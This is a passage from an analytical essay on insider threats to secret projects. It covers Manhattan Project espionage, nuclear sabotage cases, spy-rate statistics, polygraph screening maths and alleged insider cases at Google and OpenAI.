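The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the first American test, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports. Nobody knows how long the Soviets would have taken without spies. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites one estimate that the spy Klaus Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by six months to two years.

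In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets avoided the Americans' dead ends and so needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower. The manpower claim is hard to reconcile with Soviet records. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, gave official figures of more than 600,000 people in 1951, mostly miners, prospectors and construction workers. A comparable number passed through the American project. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had physicists good enough to build a bomb without espionage, though more slowly.

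Soviet intelligence officers and scientists disagreed about how much espionage had contributed to the Soviet bomb, and both groups had an obvious interest in the answer. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists were incensed and published the secret record. They accepted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it had left them many problems to solve.

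Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time the spies saved, since the Soviet scientists repeated the American work themselves. He adds that most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the spies helped less with that. Holloway's account supports this. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. A Soviet team had discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town that year, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly thought that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which may be about as much time as a very good spy saved.

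Fuchs's reports resemble algorithmic secrets more than model weights, because a bomb design is useless without factories to make the uranium or plutonium.

If Szilard was right about the eighteen months, Groves's compartmentalisation delayed the Americans by about as much time as Fuchs is estimated to have saved the Soviets.

### Two hundred suspicions of sabotage

Groves's investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. These totals come from the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the destructive energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

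The sabotage investigations found less than Groves had feared. He wanted to hear of any suspicion immediately, and his officers examined every fire, accident and breakdown that had no obvious cause. When the first giant magnets failed at an Oak Ridge uranium plant, engineers took one apart, found rust and dirt in its cooling system, and blamed the manufacturer. At another Oak Ridge plant, someone drove nails into important power cables during construction. Investigators never identified the culprit, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

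According to the National Counterintelligence Center, investigators never definitely established a case of sabotage by enemy agents. The Oregon Secretary of State's *An Enemy in the Midst* reports that the FBI investigated 19,649 suspected cases nationwide during the war and found none directed by the enemy.

Readers could reasonably distrust this result, because the same officials were badly wrong about espionage. Aftergood (2014) quotes a page of the official history, written in 1944, which claims that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information, but Fuchs was already spying by then. Still, sabotage serious enough to stop the project would have been hard to overlook, because the plants had to produce uranium and plutonium and the bomb had to explode, and both happened. A falsified AI safety test might not face any such check before the model's release.

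The spies also had no reason to sabotage the project. Germany and Japan would have gained from sabotage, but the Americans found no German or Japanese agents in the project. The Soviet Union had agents there but wanted the design, which was worth stealing only if the American bomb worked. We can therefore learn little from the absence of sabotage about a project whose rival has people inside and would prefer it to fail.

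### A small circle that leaked

Britain's early atomic work involved far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, but Moscow soon learned of it. In July 1941 a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a uranium bomb was possible. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* says an informant in the civil service told the Soviets within days of the British decision to begin work on a bomb. A summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) dates the first confirmation to September, and Holloway says the MAUD report reached Moscow in October.

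Holloway identifies the spy who passed on the report as John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who dealt with scientific advice. The six physicists had written the report for the government, so ministers had to read it, and Cairncross could see it through his job without any of the physicists betraying anyone. Another Soviet spy, Melita Norwood, was secretary to a director of the British bomb project. Someone counting the people who knew about the bomb might easily have included the scientists and ministers but left out both secretaries.

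The headcount formula's low risk estimate for a dozen people would have been badly misleading in London. Soviet intelligence had recruited Cairncross in the 1930s, before there were any atomic secrets to steal, and he rose through the civil service. A small group is safe only if its members are effectively a random sample of the population, but a patient state can place its own people where small groups are likely to form.

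The stolen report had little effect at first. Holloway says Lavrenti Beria, who controlled Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the material was so good, and in any case the German army was approaching Moscow. Kurchatov did not see it until late 1942. He then concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

### A contractor with a dictionary

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole knowledge of centrifuge designs and of the companies that supplied the parts, which was closer to what the Soviet Union had lacked. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He knew German and Dutch, and in 1974 he spent time at Urenco's plant in Almelo translating documents about an advanced centrifuge design. He returned to Pakistan with what he had learned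 at the end of 1975.

Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

The security of Urenco's secrets depended on how well another firm vetted and supervised Khan, a metallurgist, and on whoever decided that he could help with a translation. That convenient favour gave him access that no formal list of job requirements would have predicted. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and warned his superiors. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work, but by then he had probably seen what he needed.

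### The expert who helped the investigators

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people became ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against germ weapons. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for years and had the clearances his job required. He had also helped the FBI analyse the spores, since few people knew more about them. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

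As part of its evidence, the FBI genetically matched the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins looked after. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found this evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, which included Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his emails, or judge whether he was guilty.

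Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, think that Ivins probably sent the anthrax letters but may not have meant to kill anyone. On their account, he wanted to renew interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine research. Ivins never confessed, so this motive is a guess. If it is right, a check for loyalty to terrorists or foreign states would have found nothing, since Ivins might have believed he was helping the country defend itself.

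The case also shows how hard it is to investigate an expert in a small field. The FBI needed anthrax specialists to help study the anthrax, and those specialists were among its suspects.

### Damage at two power stations

The most spectacular known sabotage by an insider at a nuclear plant took place in 1982 at Koeberg, near Cape Town. Rodney Wilkinson, a white South African who worked on the site, set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel. He acted for the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. The attack caused great expense and delay but released no radiation, because the reactor had not yet begun operating.

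Wilkinson had earlier worked at the Koeberg plant, taken building plans and delivered them to the ANC, which persuaded him to go back. The theft prepared the way for his sabotage, and his second job at the plant gave him the access he needed. He was part of a large and changing construction workforce, but unlike most workers on the Manhattan Project, he had the opportunity to do serious harm. He didn't need to understand how to run a reactor, because he only had to reach one part of it.

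In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the main steam turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation. Investigators treated the damage as deliberate, and suspicion fell on people with authorised access, but the case was unsolved when last reported.

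The Doel case weakens the argument for relying on punishment to deter insiders. The operator knew what had happened and when, and had a limited list of people who could have been there, yet investigators could not identify the saboteur. It would probably be harder to identify someone who makes a small change to software that hundreds of engineers edit.

These two cases were unusual mainly in their scale. Bunn and Sagan cite an American study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980 and attributed most of them to insiders. Many of the known saboteurs seem to have meant the damage as a message to management.

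### Ten mistaken assumptions

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide as a catalogue of failures. In *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), a discussion of the later book, a speaker explained that best-practice guides seldom describe the mistakes that made the practices necessary. Each of the guide's ten lessons warns managers against an assumption.

| Assumption | A case against it |
|---|---|
| Serious insiders are a problem for other organisations | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984 |
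| Background checks solve the problem | A trusted employee of many years stole 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 |
| Somebody will act on warning signs | Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Insiders don't conspire | A group at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
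| One strong safeguard is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal that they tested |
| Staff attitudes don't matter | Guards at Y-12, an American uranium store, ignored alarms in 2012 while an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached the building |
| Insiders don't know how security works | Robert Hanssen, a Russian spy in the FBI, could check its database to see whether he was under investigation |
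| Staff follow the rules | Managers at Y-12 told guards about mock attacks up to three weeks in advance |
| Only malicious insiders matter | John Deutch, a director of the CIA, kept very sensitive files on a computer connected to the internet |
| Preventing a disaster matters more than preparing for one | Before the Fukushima accident, a Japanese agency discouraged a nuclear accident drill in case it alarmed residents |

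A two-person rule can fail when the same threat turns both people at once. Two managers had to act together to open the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. In 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them remove £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Neither manager needed to recruit the other, and vetting could not have predicted that they would help the thieves.

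Bunn and Sagan also cite a database of crimes at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. About 10 per cent of these crimes involved more than one insider, far more than would be expected if insiders acted independently. The figure can't be used directly in the earlier calculation, because many of the lone criminals didn't need a partner and the database may omit failed attempts to recruit one. Still, it suggests that conspiracy among insiders is a real danger. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts in most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated such a conspiracy as highly credible.

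In the same database, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts, which supports Sagan's warning about adding more of them.

Dividing information among many people makes it harder to steal, but it can also leave nobody with enough of it to recognise a dangerous colleague. The Manhattan Project's critics did not mention this drawback of compartmentalisation, which the Hasan case illustrates. Hasan's supervisors kept detailed files locally and destroyed them when he moved on. The formal reports that went with him were all positive, partly because a bad report would have made trouble for its author. An FBI-led team in San Diego intercepted emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist, but two offices each thought the other was watching him.

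The guide cites a study of sabotage against computer systems in which supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97 per cent of the insiders. Like the 92 per cent figure for bad events at work, which comes from the same study, this does not show how well the warning sign identifies saboteurs, because the study leaves out harmless employees who worried their colleagues just as much.

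The cheating at Y-12 may be the most relevant failure for an organisation that depends on its own tests. The guard contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses while its force scored "outstanding" in mock attacks. Its managers had told the guards which buildings would be targeted and replaced weaker guards with better ones. They were protecting their income, and probably nobody involved wanted a real intruder to succeed, but the government still could not reliably tell how well its uranium was protected.

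### Betrayals that nobody found

Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, which makes them useful as warnings but weak evidence about causes. Many organisations tolerate disgruntled staff, waive rules and trust their background checks without suffering a serious betrayal, and they rarely become case studies. To learn whether such habits raise the risk, and by how much, researchers would have to compare organisations that insiders harmed with similar ones that they didn't. Little research of this kind exists on secret projects. Bunn and Sagan complain that the nuclear industry has no routine system even for sharing its security failures, though it has one for accidents.

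The other gap, insiders nobody has discovered, is harder to fill. An informant told the FBI about Seborer in 1955, but historians did not publicly confirm that he was a spy until 2019, four years after his death in Moscow. Norwood spied into the 1970s, and the public learned her name in the 1990s. Spies leave traces in the files of the state that employed them, which historians may eventually read, but a saboteur who acted alone over a grievance leaves no such file, and the damage may be recorded only as an equipment fault.

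Even projects famous for keeping their secrets may have had traitors. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the war, and the public heard almost nothing about it until the 1970s. Yet Cairncross had also worked there, and had passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union.

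## How often insiders betray and how well screening finds them

The wartime cases show what a few spies did, but not how often insiders betray. To estimate a rate, researchers must collect every known case by the same rules and divide the total by the number of people who had the chance to betray. The longest record of this kind covers Americans who spied against their own country. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, has kept it for about three decades.

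### Americans who spied

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, counts 209 people who committed or attempted espionage between 1947 and 2015. Courts convicted most of them. The rest fled, died or made a deal before trial, but there was clear evidence against them. Most of the 209 dealt with foreign governments, although the later cases also include leaks to the press and illegal exports of military technology.

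Of the 207 spies whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. A friend or relative recruited 30 of those 87, which is evidence against treating two colleagues' betrayals as independent.

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 spies. Another 52 acted mainly out of divided loyalty, putting a different country or cause first, while 27 acted mainly from a grievance and 19 mainly to please somebody. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began before 1980. Money was less dominant among those who began after 1989, when it was the main motive for 25 and divided loyalty for 24. Motives are hard to establish, and Herbig's team had to infer them from published accounts, which sometimes contained little more than the spy's own excuses.

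About two-thirds of the spies, 138 people, began spying after the government had checked their backgrounds and given them a security clearance. More than half of those who began after 1989 were 40 or older, so a check made when they were first hired could have been decades out of date. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese student and began giving her secrets. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he reported her under a man's name.

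### A rough yearly rate

Those 138 people amount to two new spies a year over the 69 years. The number of Americans with clearances has varied, but in recent decades it has been several million. If the average was three million, then each year about one clearance holder in 1.5 million began spying and was eventually discovered. This is roughly 1,500 times lower than the 0.1 per cent assumed in the earlier calculations. At this rate, the headcount formula gives a company of 500 people one spy every 3,000 years.

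Counting undetected spies would raise the rate. PERSEREC's total was 150 in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), and some of the people added since then had begun spying long before investigators found them or made their cases public. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Ana Montes for Cuba, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned of her in 2013. If nine spies stay hidden for every one who is exposed, the rate is one in 150,000. It could hardly be as high as 0.1 per cent for clearance holders in general, because that would mean 3,000 new spies a year among three million people.

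The choice of denominator may matter even more. Many people with a clearance know little that a foreign state would want, as was the case for most workers on the Manhattan Project. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 138 spies came from the 1 per cent of clearance holders with the most valuable access, or 30,000 people. The yearly rate in that group would be one in 15,000. With nine hidden spies for each known one, it would be one in 1,500, which is close to the rate at Los Alamos. The same 138 cases are therefore consistent with a yearly risk of anywhere from 0.03 to 28 per cent for a company of 500 people, because nobody knows how many spies went undetected or how many clearance holders had secrets worth stealing.

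The count also includes some people who might never have done any harm. Investigators stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on, often by posing as the buyer. The FBI, posing as a Russian, sent a letter to Robert Hoffman, a retired navy submariner, who agreed within hours to help. He was plainly willing to betray secrets, but he might not have found a real buyer.

Herbig finds it encouraging that long spying careers have become rarer. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37 per cent lasted five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Part of this fall may be an illusion, because someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, when the count ended, and the most successful recent spies may still be spying undetected.

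### Thieves who leave and saboteurs who are dismissed

Spy cases are a poor guide to the risk ordinary companies face, since most employees who steal from a company are not backed by a foreign government. The best-known collection of company cases is at Carnegie Mellon University, where the CERT programme of the Software Engineering Institute began a joint study with the US Secret Service in 2002. The study started with about 150 cases, and by 2011 the database held more than 550 (Software Engineering Institute, 2011).

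At a security conference, Carnegie Mellon University (2006) presented 116 insider cases of three main types. Of these, 54 involved sabotage of computer systems, 44 involved fraud and 40 involved theft of intellectual property. The total exceeds 116 because some insiders did more than one of these things. The typical fraudster was a current employee in a non-technical job who wanted money. Fraudsters were as likely to be women as men.

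Saboteurs tended to be technical staff with a grievance. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* opens with a system administrator who had built and run a defence manufacturer's computer network and was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. The company then dismissed him for mistreating his co-workers. After he had gone, code he had planted earlier began deleting files.

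Cancelling his passwords on the day he left would not have helped, because he had set up the sabotage while still a trusted employee. A company that wants to prevent this kind of sabotage has to pay attention from the demotion or dispute onward, which may be months before anyone thinks of dismissal.

Thieves were more likely to be thinking about their future. They took plans, source code or customer data to start a business, make money or impress a new employer. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) found that many of them stole within 30 days of leaving, which makes sense because employees who plan to stay have little use for their own copies of company files.

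Like the sabotage figures cited earlier, the database covers only people who were caught, so it can't show how common either crime is. The Secret Service and CERT researchers warned that it is hard to estimate how often companies face insider attacks.

Lawsuits provide another rough measure. Plaintiffs filed around 1,500 trade secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before and the most in at least a decade, according to figures from the legal data firm Lex Machina, published by Mint. The increase could mean more theft, or that secrets have become valuable enough to be worth a lawsuit. A suit is only an allegation, and many thefts never reach court because the company doesn't notice them or prefers to keep quiet.

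### Why carelessness fills the totals

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes the largest regular count of security failures, using cases from almost a hundred organisations. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, mostly from 2025. A breach here means that data definitely reached someone who should not have had it. Insiders played a part in 12 per cent of breaches, down from 18 per cent the year before.

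Most of these people were not insiders in the sense used here, because they meant no harm. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong address or leaving a database open to the internet. Only 766 involved deliberate misuse of access. In 60 per cent of those the motive was convenience, such as emailing files to a private account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33 per cent, espionage in 4 per cent and a grudge in 4 per cent. If these shares hold for all 766, about 300 of the 22,000 breaches, or 1.4 per cent, had a motive other than convenience.

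Carelessness dominates Verizon's data partly because anyone can make a mistake on any day, while few people ever want to rob their employer. Carelessness is also much easier to detect. The wrong recipient may report a misdirected letter, and a security researcher who finds an open database may warn its owner. Nearly all the mistakes in the data exposed personal information, and the law often requires organisations to disclose such exposures. An employee who copies a secret design, by contrast, may be using access the company granted, and there may be no outsider to complain. Sabotage is rarely counted as a breach, since it need not expose any data.

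The 12 per cent is a share of breaches, not a rate of betrayal, so it can fall even if insiders are just as active as before. Verizon recorded a large rise in break-ins from outside, and it attributes part of the recent decline in misuse to changes in which organisations supplied data. The reported motives also vary widely between editions. In 2024, the *Privilege Misuse* chapter listed espionage as a motive in 46 per cent of misuse breaches, more than ten times the share in 2026, and employees are unlikely to have changed so much in two years.

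### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A company that can't tell how many of its staff will betray it might still hope to find them by testing everyone. Many American security agencies use the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The most thorough review of whether it works, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" but did not conclude that the test was worthless.

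Across 52 sets of laboratory data on polygraph tests, the National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A test this accurate could be quite useful to a detective with two suspects, one of whom is guilty.

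Screening a workforce is much harder, because almost everybody in it is innocent. The examiner has to choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The results below are for 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and assume an index of 0.86 and that the scores of liars and truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width.

| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
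|---|---|---|---|
| To catch 80 per cent of spies | 8 | 2 | about 2,460 |
| To fail only 1 per cent of loyal employees | about 2 | about 8 | about 100 |

With the first setting, only one in 300 of those who fail is a spy, so the employer must investigate nearly 2,500 people or damage the careers of thousands who have done nothing wrong. With the second setting, most of the spies pass and may be trusted more than before. Even with a better test, one with an index of 0.91, catching eight spies would mean failing about 1,460 loyal employees.

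This problem arises because the base rate, the share of employees who are spies, is low. Here it is one in 1,000, which is still far higher than the PERSEREC figures suggest for clearance holders in general. If there were only one spy among the 10,000, the first setting would still fail about 2,460 loyal employees and have an 80 per cent chance of catching the spy.

The calculation may also overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Volunteers in a laboratory have less to lose than an employee whose career is at stake, and the National Research Council noted that truthful people who are very anxious about the test may fail it. Most of the evidence concerned specific events, such as a known crime, whereas screening covers anything a person might have done over many years. The National Academies' announcement of the findings, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), said that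 the government should not rely on the test to screen employees.

Spies can also prepare for polygraphs. Cuban intelligence gave Velazquez and Montes practice tests during their training in 1985, and Montes went on spying until 2001. But Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, 16 months after he began spying. That led to surveillance and an inquiry into his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him the following year. His case supports using a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate further, provided that investigators have time to look into everyone else who fails.

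Polygraphs might also help even if they are inaccurate, because someone who believes they work may confess or decide not to apply for the job. Any such benefit depends on people continuing to believe in a test that scientists have publicly criticised.

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, later reduced the group subject to screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in the most sensitive posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With the first setting in the table, this would cut the number of loyal people who fail from about 4,900 to between 500 and 600. The department would test about nine-tenths fewer people, but if spies concentrate where the best secrets are, its chance of catching one would fall by much less than that.

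### Background checks and watching behaviour

Background checks can at least establish facts, such as a false degree or a hidden bankruptcy, but they face the same base-rate problem. Debts, divorces and resentment are common among people who never betray anyone, so a check strict enough to exclude everyone with such a problem would also exclude many loyal and talented people. It would still miss someone whose trouble starts five years later.

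A check is also useless if the employer doesn't apply it. In 1985 Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had lost a job at the FBI, had been through several years of drug rehabilitation and had no clearance. The firm had lied to government auditors about its security procedures. Within two months of starting, Jeffries took home a pile of classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Union.

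Known spies have more often been discovered through surveillance or a tip. Published accounts of the PERSEREC cases mention a method of detection 258 times, including surveillance 83 times, tips 71 times and confessions 24 times. These counts may be misleading, because governments conceal how they catch spies, and surveillance often begins only after something else has raised suspicion. Still, the tips suggest that a company should make it easy for employees to report a colleague.

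Monitoring works best when it focuses on times when theft is more likely, or on actions that thieves take and other employees rarely do. Suppose that 50 of a company's 500 employees leave each year, that the company suffers one theft every two years, and that half of all thefts happen in the last month before the thief leaves. Then about one leaver in 200 steals during that month, compared with one employee in 1,000 over a whole year. The reviewer needs to check only one month of activity for each leaver, and can look for copied files instead of nervousness. Verizon reports that a simple review of activity when someone with sensitive access leaves has caught many breaches.

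This would do nothing about a spy who intends to stay for twenty years. It would also miss a thief who copied the files before the period under review, and employees may learn how long that period is.

Other signals are much harder to interpret. One of Verizon's contributors, which monitors almost 270,000 work computers, found that about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Verizon suggests that an outsider could blackmail such people into helping, but nobody has shown how many of the roughly 540 employees this rate implies were ever approached. Coercion was rare in the PERSEREC cases, which is a reason to doubt Verizon's suggestion, though blackmail may be easier now than it was for most of the period those cases cover.

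### Removing people before anything happens

The American armed forces run personnel reliability programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons, and similar ones for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Supervisors and medical staff keep assessing people after they have been approved, looking for drug use, heavy drinking, mental illness and bad judgement. They can withdraw someone's access because they doubt the person's reliability, without proof of wrongdoing.

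These programmes are meant to prevent accidents as well as betrayal. A drunk technician is dangerous near a nuclear weapon even if loyal, so removing one makes an accident less likely. It is much harder to know whether the removals prevent theft or sabotage.

Suppose a programme covers 10,000 people, ten of whom would betray it if they kept their access, and removes 300 of them. If the reasons for removal have nothing to do with betrayal, the programme will on average remove 0.3 of the ten. If the people removed are ten times as likely to betray it as their colleagues, it will remove about 2.4. The official record would look the same in both cases, with 300 removals and perhaps no known betrayal among them, because nobody can observe what people would have done with access they have lost.

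Researchers could in principle compare people inside such a programme with similar people outside it. To have a good chance of showing that the programme halves a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, they would need to follow about 47,000 people in each group for a year and detect every betrayal. If the risk were as low as the rate of known spying among American clearance holders, each group would need about 70 million people. No employer is large enough to run that trial, which helps explain why there is so little solid evidence for personnel security.

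A strict programme may create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. Employees who expect to lose their posts if they admit to depression or a drinking problem have a reason to hide it, and their friends have a reason to help. Removal is also the kind of bad event at work that often comes before sabotage. Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access to classified work in 2011. He retired, taking technical data about the network that controls military satellites, and later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent who he believed was working for China.

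## Known and alleged insider cases at AI companies

AI companies have too short a history for a count like PERSEREC's, and few of their insider cases are public. In the best documented one, a jury convicted an engineer of stealing secrets from Google. An OpenAI engineer was awaiting trial in late November 2026. In the remaining cases, nearly all public information comes from the employer that made the accusation.

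### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). If that is right, a background check in 2019 would have found nothing. The same may be true of many of the spies PERSEREC counted.

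According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's specialised chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large AI models. Meanwhile, he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The trade secrets could have helped a company train a model but did not include a trained one, so they resemble Khan's centrifuge designs more than a finished weapon.

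Google uncovered the uploads after learning that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms*. This was in late 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began. By then Ding was about to leave Google and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Most of the copying had ended eight months before he resigned, so a review of only his last month at work would have missed it. Managers might have noticed his absences sooner, but prosecutors said a former intern swiped Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

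Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They wanted to show that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents, as the law requires for trade secrets. The jury convicted him anyway, but it may have accepted the number and still thought Google's precautions were reasonable.

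If 160,000 people did have access to the documents, Google could have reduced the risk far more by restricting access than by vetting people better. Even at the rate of known spying among American clearance holders, about one in 1.5 million a year, the chance that at least one of 160,000 people would spy in a given year is about 10 per cent. Vetting that caught half of all future spies would lower this to about 5 per cent, while limiting access to 500 people would lower it to about 0.03 per cent.

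### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required prosecutors to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his ruling that the evidence was insufficient for the period from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files. Some of the clearest evidence about the Chinese state came from after that period, including Ding's application in late 2023 to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

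The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports in *ארה"ב זועמת* that the Justice Department is also appealing, over the loss of the espionage counts.

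The convictions do not establish that anyone else received the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Yet in October Mint carried a Wall Street Journal article stating that a court had convicted Ding of giving the material to China. People who cite the case as proof of Chinese state espionage are relying on the part of the verdict that the judge overturned.

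In October the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm that allegedly provided the company's first funding, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denies having invested, and the State Department did not have to prove its claim to a jury.

Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that the publicity was enough to deter others, because he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Chhabria thought the offence too serious for that and also mentioned deterrence. The lawyers' argument is weak for someone in Ding's position. He already planned to leave Google and run a company in China, so he was ready to give up an American career. A year in prison may not deter such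 a person either, if the company could be worth many millions.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him nearby on several dates.

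No footage shows who installed the recorder, because the room had no camera in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, prosecutors say that a camera installed in early October filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The authorities arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

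In November prosecutors made broader allegations, including that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. The recordings allegedly covered dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also accused him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a business deal. A recorder installed on 28 September could not have captured 160 hours by the 30th, so if the prosecutors are right, most of the recording took place earlier, and OpenAI missed it until a routine check of the room.

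OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This was an early assessment by a company with an obvious interest in reassuring people, but nothing prosecutors have since said in public contradicts it. The alleged recordings could matter even if no weights were taken, because an executive might explain an algorithmic secret in a few sentences or reveal how far ahead of its rivals the company thinks it is.

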